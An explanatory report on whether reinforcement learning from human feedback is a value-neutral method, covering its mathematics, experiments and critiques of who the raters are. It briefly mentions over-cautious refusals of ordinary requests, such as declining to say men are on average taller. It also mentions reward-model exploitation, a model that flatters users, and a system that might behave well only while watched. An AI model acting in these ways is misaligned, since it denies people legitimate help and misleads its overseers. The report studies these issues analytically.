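# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a general-purpose method, or is it specialised for particular values?

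## How a model is trained on human judgements, and how the dispute arose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards the system for success, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps people around the house. In RLHF, developers instead show people samples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a measure of success to their answers.

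Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and video games, later used it to improve machine-written summaries, and by 2022 were using it to make language models follow instructions. Many people now know it as the training that stops a chatbot from saying offensive things, and the dispute arose from that reputation. Some hold that the method is not tied to particular values, so the same algorithm would work for racism, gender or any other target if the human judgements changed. Others hold that RLHF, as companies practise it, suits only certain goals or can affect only what a person can see in an answer.

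### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict each next word or piece of a word from the ones before. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but its continuations are not always useful. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may produce four more geography questions, because quiz sheets look like that. It can also continue a racist rant or a civil-rights speech, depending on how the text opens. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that a model should be able to identify a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it half the time. Further training has to select among the behaviours that the model's existing knowledge makes possible.

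The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure in three stages, and its outline has changed little since. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the same three stages, while *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four because it counts the collection of judgements separately.

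Training on human judgements starts with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they could spot harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for later use.

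Next come the comparisons. The starting model writes several answers to one prompt, and a rater says which is better. People often find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so the data grew quickly. The raters had written instructions: they were to work out what the user wanted, and to take into account whether an answer was true and whether it was toxic or biased. Where helping the user conflicted with avoiding harm, the training data gave priority to helping. Any two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. (The rater need not be a person. Another model can supply the verdicts.)

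### The reward model

A pile of comparisons cannot grade a new answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer to any prompt a single number. What links the numbers to the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, A has a 73% chance, and if it is three points higher, A has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

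This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The formula also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, the reward model can represent that only as a smaller gap between the answers' scores.

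Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. That is close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another. The result is good, but it covers only contractors whom one company recruited for one project. The paper states that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people" and not to human values in general.

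### Optimising the policy

The language model now becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm raises or lowers the probability of answers like it. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on about 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels at all, since the reward model did the grading. The quantity to maximise is

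$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy π generates for the prompts x. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's probability for the same answer, averaged over the policy's answers. If the two models are identical, every ratio is one and the divergence is zero.

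The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. The logarithm of twenty is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is 0.3 points of reward, and the change is worthwhile only if the answer's score more than makes up for it. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model, even where moving further away would earn a higher score.

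The penalty limits how far training can move the model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. It makes mistakes on very different answers, and training the policy to score well will lead it to answers that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can converge on a single high-scoring answer. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

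The procedure worked very well at its own aim of producing answers that people prefer. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Doing without the reward model

Running PPO on a language model is expensive and often unstable, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip it. The objective above has an exact solution, which expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. They turned that relation round, expressed the reward in terms of the policy, and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model drops out. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible, which a developer can compute directly from the comparisons:

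$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In each comparison, y_w is the answer that won, y_l is the one that lost, and π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to the prompt. The quantity d(y) measures how much more likely that answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the winner's d rises relative to the loser's. At the start, the policy is identical to the starting model, so d is zero for both answers and σ gives one half, which means that the policy, read as a judge, gives each answer an even chance of winning. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the most weight on pairs the policy still has in the wrong order. Once the policy favours the winner by three points on the reward scale, the pair's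 weight is about a tenth of what it was at the start.

This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), matched or outperformed PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarisation and single-turn dialogue in tests on models of up to six billion parameters.

Whether DPO counts as RLHF depends partly on how RLHF is defined. DPO's inventors presented it as an alternative to RLHF, and strictly speaking it involves no reinforcement learning. But Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO and its relatives as solving the same RLHF objective by other means, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat optimising a policy directly on human feedback as RLHF without the reward-learning step. This report uses RLHF in the broad sense that includes DPO, which is more useful for the dispute about values because DPO and RLHF with a reward model both take their values from the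 same data, the record of which answers people preferred.

### ChatGPT and "I love racism"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. It also acknowledged that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and users found such cases within days.

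In December Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the account of RLHF that many people outside the field read first. He wrote that journalists try to trick every new chatbot into saying "I love racism", and the company tries to stop them. OpenAI did this with RLHF, in which trainers "punish" the model for that answer and "reward" it for a polite disclaimer. He insisted that this "isn't just adding in a million special cases". He argued that the model generalises, so punishing it for "I love racism" should also make it less likely to say "I love sexism". This was a reasonable expectation at the time, but he offered no experiment to support it.

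Alexander did not think the method worked well. He objected that users could still get round it with clever prompts, and that a sufficiently capable system might behave well only while someone was watching. His other objection, which bears more on values, was that in practice RLHF aligns a model to whatever makes hired raters reward it. He guessed that raters wanted answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive all at once. When those aims conflict, training a model on one can make it worse at another. He showed ChatGPT declining to say that men are on average taller than women, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one.

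To show how slow the process was, he cited a figure from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of about 6,000 corrected errors to halve the failure rate. This figure doesn't quite describe RLHF, though people have repeated it as if it did. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier, a network that sorts text into categories, to reject any continuation of a story in which somebody got hurt. They did not train a policy on comparisons, and the model that wrote the continuations received no reward or punishment from the classifier. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would let through, and Redwood retrained it on what they found: 1,492 examples written unaided and 4,904 written with a software tool, as well as some 12,500 automatic paraphrases.

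The "halving" refers to how quickly contractors found failures. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes on average to find one before this training and 26 minutes after it, as Alexander had reported in an earlier post, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* On ordinary stories, where nobody was trying to fool it, the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after. The figure is therefore part of the history of the argument, but it is weak evidence of how many comparisons a language model needed then, or needs now, to stop showing a prejudice.

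By then, others were arguing over what the technique was for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop RLHF, published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* the same month. By alignment he meant the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. If researchers solved it, he wrote, each developer could decide for itself whether its systems discuss politics or produce sexual content. He worried that people annoyed by timid chatbots would blame the technique for the companies' choices. One reader complained in the comments that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness each mattered more in the work on ChatGPT than political correctness did. He also doubted that any technique could serve the values of humanity as a whole but not those of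 some part of it. That is about as plain a statement of neutrality as the early debate contains, although it concerns alignment in general, not RLHF.

Stephen Casper, another researcher, answered that safety work should address present-day problems, including bias and fairness. He argued that handling these well would produce tools and laws useful against larger dangers. In his view, a racist chatbot is a proper test of the technique rather than a distraction.

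### What "works for any value" can mean

Someone who says that RLHF works for any value without modification may be making one of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest sense in which the method is general-purpose is that the same update rule runs whatever the comparisons are about. None of the formulas above contains a term for race or gender, so the same program can train on comparisons about racism, sexism or rhyme. This is true but nearly trivial, because the program would also run on comparisons that somebody had labelled by tossing a coin.

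A stronger claim is that the same pipeline, given judgements that reflect a new target, moves the model towards that target. This can only be settled by experiment, which means choosing a target, collecting the judgements, training the model and measuring the result. InstructGPT is a partial test. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two standard tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. This seems to be only weak evidence against the claim, because Ouyang and colleagues did not collect comparisons aimed at stereotypes. Their raters judged the general quality of answers, mostly to customers' requests, and answers that denigrated a protected group were too rare for the team to measure any difference between models.

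The strongest claim is that the pipeline works equally well for every target, meaning that the same number of comparisons changes the model's behaviour as much and as reliably, with no more damage to its other behaviour. Testing this would require comparing several targets, using the same resources for each. Neither InstructGPT nor the Redwood project attempted such a test, and Redwood had only one target.

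Much of the dispute comes from confusing RLHF's update rule with a particular pipeline that uses it. One person points out that nothing in the loss function is specific to racism, and another cites a test on which a trained model still stereotypes. Both can be right, because the update rule is the same whatever the subject, while the test result applies to one pipeline and the data it used. A defender who claims that RLHF can remove any prejudice needs experiments as well as the loss function. The critic also needs experiments, because a poor score after training on general helpfulness does not show what training on comparisons about stereotypes would have done.

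## The case that the method is general: the values are in the data

People who regard RLHF as general-purpose tend to think that the training procedure has no goal of its own and that the human comparisons supply one. They can cite experiments, although the first ones involved robots and video games rather than prejudice.

### Backflips and level driving

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score. A person watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the agents on the model's output instead of a score. The contractors who judged most of the clips had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took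 three to five seconds per comparison.

On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the real score. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but with human raters it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

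The behaviours for which no score existed are more relevant to the dispute. With the same settings as before, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. With 800 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg. In the benchmark runs of Enduro, a racing game in which the player is supposed to overtake other cars, raters had rewarded progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned to overtake. When about 1,300 comparisons favoured keeping level with the other cars instead, the agent learned to do that much of the time. The two goals were incompatible, but the game and the learning algorithm were the same and only the judgements differed, so this is close to a controlled test of the claim that the values are in the data.

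The test was small, though. The researchers supplied the judgements for the three new behaviours themselves, and assessed the results by watching videos. The robots and the games also needed different reinforcement learning algorithms, so only the outer procedure of comparing behaviours, fitting a reward and optimising it stayed the same across all the tasks.

A more serious objection is that a game's design can reveal its goal. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in many Atari games an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward, often score well. They also cite a simulated robot that reached about a third of expert performance on a constant reward, because staying upright for longer earned more of it. When the environment already gives clues to the goal, success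 is weak evidence that the agent learned it from the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had partly anticipated this by preventing robot episodes from ending early when the robot fell and by hiding lost lives from the game-playing agents. The objection also has little force against the backflips or the driving level with other cars, since nothing in a racing game's design suggests that a player should avoid overtaking.

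### A blank called P

Shah and colleagues accept the general view and discuss its good and bad implications. They designed their contest around tasks in the building game Minecraft that nobody knows how to score by formula, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. They also argue that a legislature cannot simply require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody can define those words precisely enough for a machine. It could instead require developers to train their systems to match what a reasonable person means by some property P. Developers would use human feedback to teach the system the concept, and the argument applies whatever P is.

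The contest proposal calls learning from human feedback "omni-use". Researchers had already used it to make language models summarise well, and the proposal says others could use it to "produce hate speech targeted against specific groups". This is a very direct statement of the general view, and it comes from people who were promoting the technique. But it is a prediction, and the contest did not test it. Nor could the contest have tested the generality of any one algorithm, because entrants were free to use any method and to write different code for each task. The proposal also concedes that the technique can only match a particular person's idea of the goal, which leaves open what to do when reasonable people disagree.

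A commenter in an online argument about whether RLHF helps with AI safety said that developers could use it to train either a moderator that removes spambots or a spambot. To train the moderator, they would give it powers over a website and have people grade its reasoning. To train the spambot, they would have people rate how human its messages look and how much they make the reader want to buy something. The commenter thought the spambot would be easier to train. So someone can believe that RLHF can be used for any goal and still think that some goals are easier to train for than others.

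Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on the robot experiments, saw it as an advantage that the method can instil different values. In the discussion under his December 2022 post, he argued that it is better for people to choose how AI systems behave than to leave it to accidents of the training technique. On that view, a method that could instil only inoffensiveness would be worse, even for people who like inoffensive chatbots.

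### Why every target has a reward

The general view also has a mathematical argument behind it, which is stronger than the observation that the code contains no term for race. It starts from the objective that training maximises: the expected reward, minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this quantity is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

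The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divided by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model towards high-reward answers. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could already produce.

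To see why nothing beats this policy, take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective, for any policy q that a developer might try, leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the single best choice.

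The general view needs the converse, which *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets out. Start from any behaviour you like, written as a target distribution over answers, and give each answer the reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + C$$

where C is any constant. Put this into the formula for the optimum. The starting model's probabilities cancel, the constant disappears into Z, and what remains is exactly the target. The target must not include answers to which the starting model gives zero probability, since multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. On paper this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost any string of words some probability, however tiny. There is a similar limit at the other end. An answer that the target rules out completely would need a reward of minus infinity, so with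 ordinary scores training can make it as rare as anyone wants but never strictly impossible.

In their work on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry formula can be written in this form for some policy, if rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are treated as the same. Rewards and policies therefore correspond one to one, so a developer who trains the policy directly, as in DPO, can still target any values that a separate reward model could have represented.

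### Flipping the labels

Suppose, for example, that β is 1 and that the starting model responds to a certain prompt with a stereotyped answer A 60% of the time and a fair answer B 40% of the time. Raters compare the two and choose B in 90% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference means odds of nine to one, so B's reward must exceed A's by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

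The optimum multiplies the starting odds of B against A by 9, which is e raised to that gap. The odds rise from two thirds (40 to 60) to 6, and B's share rises from 40% to about 86%. If every label is flipped, so that the data record a 90% preference for A, the same code divides the starting odds by 9, and B's share falls from 40% to about 7%.

The strength of the penalty changes how far the model moves, and the labels determine the direction:

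| Raters' choices | Share of B with β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% prefer the fair answer B | 67% | 86% | 98% |
| Evenly split | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% prefer the stereotyped answer A | 18% | 7% | 1% |

At β = 1, the trained model would match the raters' 90% only if it had started at 50–50. Here it started with a lean towards the stereotype, and the penalty preserves part of that lean. With β at 0.5, the model gives the fair answer more often than the raters chose it. So even in this idealised case, the finished model's values depend on the starting model and the choice of β as well as on the comparisons. A defender can reply that this is a matter of degree, since enough agreement among raters, or a small enough β, outweighs any starting lean short of certainty.

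### Laboratories aim the same training at politics

If RLHF can train a model towards any values, companies should be able to use it for something other than inoffensiveness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one attempt. The company wants its chatbot Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and care. In what it calls character training, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to a list of written traits. Two of these traits, in use since early 2024, are to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it regularly revises the traits, so changing the target values starts with editing the list. The post describes human judgement entering through the written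 traits and doesn't mention people comparing answers, which makes character training a borderline case of RLHF.

To measure the result, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covered a topic from two opposing sides, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally engaged, detailed and well supported.

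| Model | Even-handedness score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Five months later, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) described the same kind of training and gave scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These are good scores, but they are weak evidence about what the training did. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of one model before and after character training. For the test, it also instructed its models to be even-handed through a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation, and it says such prompts can make a substantial difference. A grader other than Claude might have scored the answers differently, although GPT-5, given the same grading instructions, agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92%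 of the time.

Other companies have political targets of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction" and sets out a way to measure it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have chosen a different target for its ratings. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI told the people who rate its chatbot Grok to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". He was writing after Grok had posted pro-Nazi remarks in July 2025. Snoswell thinks Grok's system prompt was a likely key factor in those remarks, so they are weak evidence of how far raters can push a model. The Anthropic and xAI cases do show that developers treat the goal of this stage as a setting they can choose.

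### From a suitable reward to a trained model

The converse theorem proves less than it seems to, because it holds for every policy, including the failures. If training goes wrong and a model flatters every user, putting the model's probabilities into the reward formula gives a reward for which that model is optimal. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* applies the identity to the network's policy at each moment of training, but notes that training need not be maximising any fixed score. The theorem therefore shows that a reward can express fairness, at least where fairness means a certain spread of answers to each prompt, but it doesn't show whether a given set of comparisons will produce that spread.

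This requires the raters' choices to lead to the right reward, which they do under some conditions. Suppose one answer in each comparison comes from a writer who already behaves as the target requires, the other comes from the starting model, and the writer's answer always wins. A Bradley–Terry fit to enough such pairs yields exactly the reward in the converse, with β equal to 1. In the example above, a writer who gives the fair answer 86% of the time would produce data in which B beats A nine times out of ten when the two meet. *RLVF* (2024), a study of how to train models on written feedback, demonstrates the same relation in a toy setting, where the reward learned from comparisons matched the theoretical one perfectly. Training with β at 1 recovered the target policy, and a smaller β exaggerated the difference between the target and the starting model.

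Real raters are further from the ideal, as the robot experiments illustrate. The standard versions of those tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means that human comparisons nearly matched the real score on tasks from which the researchers had already removed a part that viewers could not judge.

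The timing of the judgements matters as well. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. This happened because the early clips contained too little good play for the comparisons to cover winning, not because anyone had preferred endless rallies. The remedy was to keep asking for judgements as the agent improved.

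Language adds an ambiguity that the two-answer example leaves out. Suppose the fair answer B is also longer than A. The raters' choices on this prompt then fit a preference for length as well as they fit a preference for fairness, and the reward model has to extend one or the other to unlabelled prompts. If it has learned to reward length, flipping the labels will make the model's answers shorter, but the model may be no more prejudiced than before. The proof avoids this problem by treating each prompt separately and letting the policy take any probabilities at all. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its answers to different prompts cannot vary independently.

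Training may also fail to reach the optimum. If the answer a developer wants has a probability of one in a million under the starting model, and all other answers earn the same reward as each other, raising it to an even chance requires a reward gap of β times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8β. With β at 1, raters would have to prefer the answer 999,999 times out of a million, and people are not that consistent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would cap even the most obvious preference at 95%. With β at 0.1, a preference of about 80% would be enough, but lowering β weakens the penalty and so leaves the policy freer to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

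Even then, someone has to see the answer before they can prefer it. A developer who samples 100,000 answers to that prompt has only about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. Supervised fine-tuning usually solves this problem by making the answer common enough to compare, but then some of the generality comes from that earlier stage rather than from preference training.

Two training procedures can produce different models even when they should theoretically reach the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, in which developers train a model for a while, make the result the new starting model, and train again. According to the formula for the optimum, two rounds with β at 1 should give the same policy as one round with β at 0.5, because each round multiplies the odds by the same factor.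 In the experiments, the two procedures reached equivalent scores from the reward model, but the true reward, meaning the quality that the reward model is supposed to measure, was significantly higher with resets. The formula cannot explain this difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the dynamics of optimisation. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same comparisons and reach the same score, yet produce models that differ in how well they serve the value both had in mind.

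## The case that the method is specialised: what its ordinary use builds in

Critics who call RLHF specialised are talking about the method as companies practise it. They think the particular instructions, raters and tests that companies use already direct it towards particular values. They can still accept that the mathematics of RLHF favours no value over another.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

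In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a language model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model clearly attempts the task and is concise. An honest one gives accurate information, and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias". They picked these criteria because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want. They also warned that the criteria were partly subjective, and that anyone deploying a model would have to take responsibility for defining alignment.

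Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that the field kept the criteria but neglected the warning. Researchers now report that RLHF made a model more helpful or less harmful without defining either term. One example Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give is an assistant that Bai and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2022. The paper about it, republished on HackerNoon as *Helpful and harmless AI alignment training improves performance*, describes two tasks. In both, raters talked to the model and chose between two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into, for example, planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit".

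OpenAI's target for InstructGPT was much the same. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, truthful and harmless. Over 96% of their data was in English. Raters checking the finished model's answers for harm judged, among other things, whether each answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

A team that reuses such guidelines, comparisons and tests will tend to get a courteous assistant for English-speaking customers, even if it wanted something else. Jessica Dai makes this point in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, where she calls RLHF "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and compares it to the focus groups that companies use in marketing.

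Some of these defaults could even hinder a developer who wants a model not to demean people. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it refuses to tell a story about a trans person. A rater looking for harm may approve of the refusal, but it can suggest that something is wrong with the subject. They also object to asking which of two replies is less harmful, since both may be bad. This objection is partly right, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Comparing a vicious insult with a milder one teaches the reward model which is worse, but only comparisons with a decent reply can teach it that both are unacceptable.

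Defenders of the general view can answer most of this by saying that developers could change the instructions. Anthropic's harmlessness data show how little else would have to change. The raters chose the more harmful reply, so developers who want a harmless assistant already have to reverse the labels. Without that reversal, the same comparisons would train the model to be as harmful as possible.

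### What RLHF inherited from engineering

Some assumptions are harder to replace because they come with the mathematics. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method to control theory, psychology and economics. In control theory, an engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can measure how much it uses. RLHF keeps much of the same optimisation mathematics but replaces the measurement with a model of what people prefer.

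Lambert and colleagues write that developers who use the method assume that people have preferences, that any preference can be expressed as a number, that a higher number means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. But some economists think preferences are nearly impossible to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. Preferences also change over time, whereas a reward function is supposed to return the same value for the same situation.

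If these assumptions matter, RLHF should suit goals that come in degrees, such as clarity, better than prohibitions, because on a single scale enough helpfulness can outweigh an insult. The previous section's result, that some reward exists for almost any target behaviour, partly addresses this worry. A developer can score demeaning answers so low that the best policy almost never gives them.

It does not help when opinions change. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that a trained model reflects at best "what some people thought at one particular time", so developers have to keep deciding which changes in opinion justify retraining. This problem affects every training target, though it is presumably worse where norms change quickly, as they do with the acceptable names for groups of people.

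### Who the raters are

The 40 or so contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had passed a screening test, which might have selected for unusual tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by hiring more people from the same sources without the test. The unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones (77% of the time against 73%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who disagree about politics could easily agree that GPT-3, a raw text predictor, was worse. Ouyang and colleagues wanted more work on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

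People disagree about racism. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, give the example "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", which some people would call hate speech and others a legitimate political opinion. Even people who agree that it is hateful may weigh that against freedom of speech differently. Arzberger and colleagues call it the "tyranny of the crowd worker" when a few annotators, or the people who write their guidelines, settle such questions for everyone. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, makes a similar complaint in its newsletter, which describes RLHF as training models to earn the approval of "whoever happens to give feedback", including users who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT.

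Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that hiring different raters would solve the problem, because workers from many countries still have an incentive to supply the judgements they think their mostly American employers want. This seems right, but it also supports the general view. If raters follow their employer's wishes, an employer with different wishes will get different judgements, which is roughly what we would expect if the method were general-purpose. The argument is therefore better evidence that RLHF serves whoever pays for it than that it serves particular values.

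### What 1,500 people asked for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what a wider group would choose, using answers that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries gave to an earlier survey, PRISM. The participants had imagined instructing an AI model and described in a few sentences how it should behave.

When the researchers sorted the answers by the values mentioned, truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Some respondents made opposite requests about safety restrictions and about how human-like a model should seem.

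These percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and someone who did not mention truthfulness may still care about it. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and their agreement with the first was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the errors would have to be very large for these people to all want the same assistant.

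Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call finding more representative raters "relatively straightforward". They are more worried that a comparison does not record why the rater chose an answer, how strongly the rater preferred it, or whether the reason was a passing taste or a moral commitment. They argue that RLHF therefore cannot distinguish a preference from a value.

This is true of any one comparison, but less true of a whole dataset. Suppose that one prompt has three possible answers: one tidy and respectful, one untidy and respectful, and one tidy and demeaning. Raters pick the tidy, respectful answer over each of the others 90% of the time. The formula then puts both of the others 2.2 points below it and predicts that they would tie, as if an untidy layout were as bad as an insult. Now suppose that raters also compare those two answers with each other, just as often, and choose the respectful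 one 95% of the time. No set of scores can match all three results exactly, but the best fit is clearly better than a tie:

| Comparison | Raters choosing the first | Fitted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidy and respectful, against untidy and respectful | 90% | 83% |
| Tidy and respectful, against tidy and demeaning | 90% | 97% |
| Untidy and respectful, against tidy and demeaning | 95% | 88% |

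In this fit, the insult lowers the score by about 3.5 points and the untidiness by about 1.6. So the reward model can learn that respect matters more than tidiness, provided that someone includes comparisons where the two conflict. If raters prefer the tidy insult, it will learn the reverse. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

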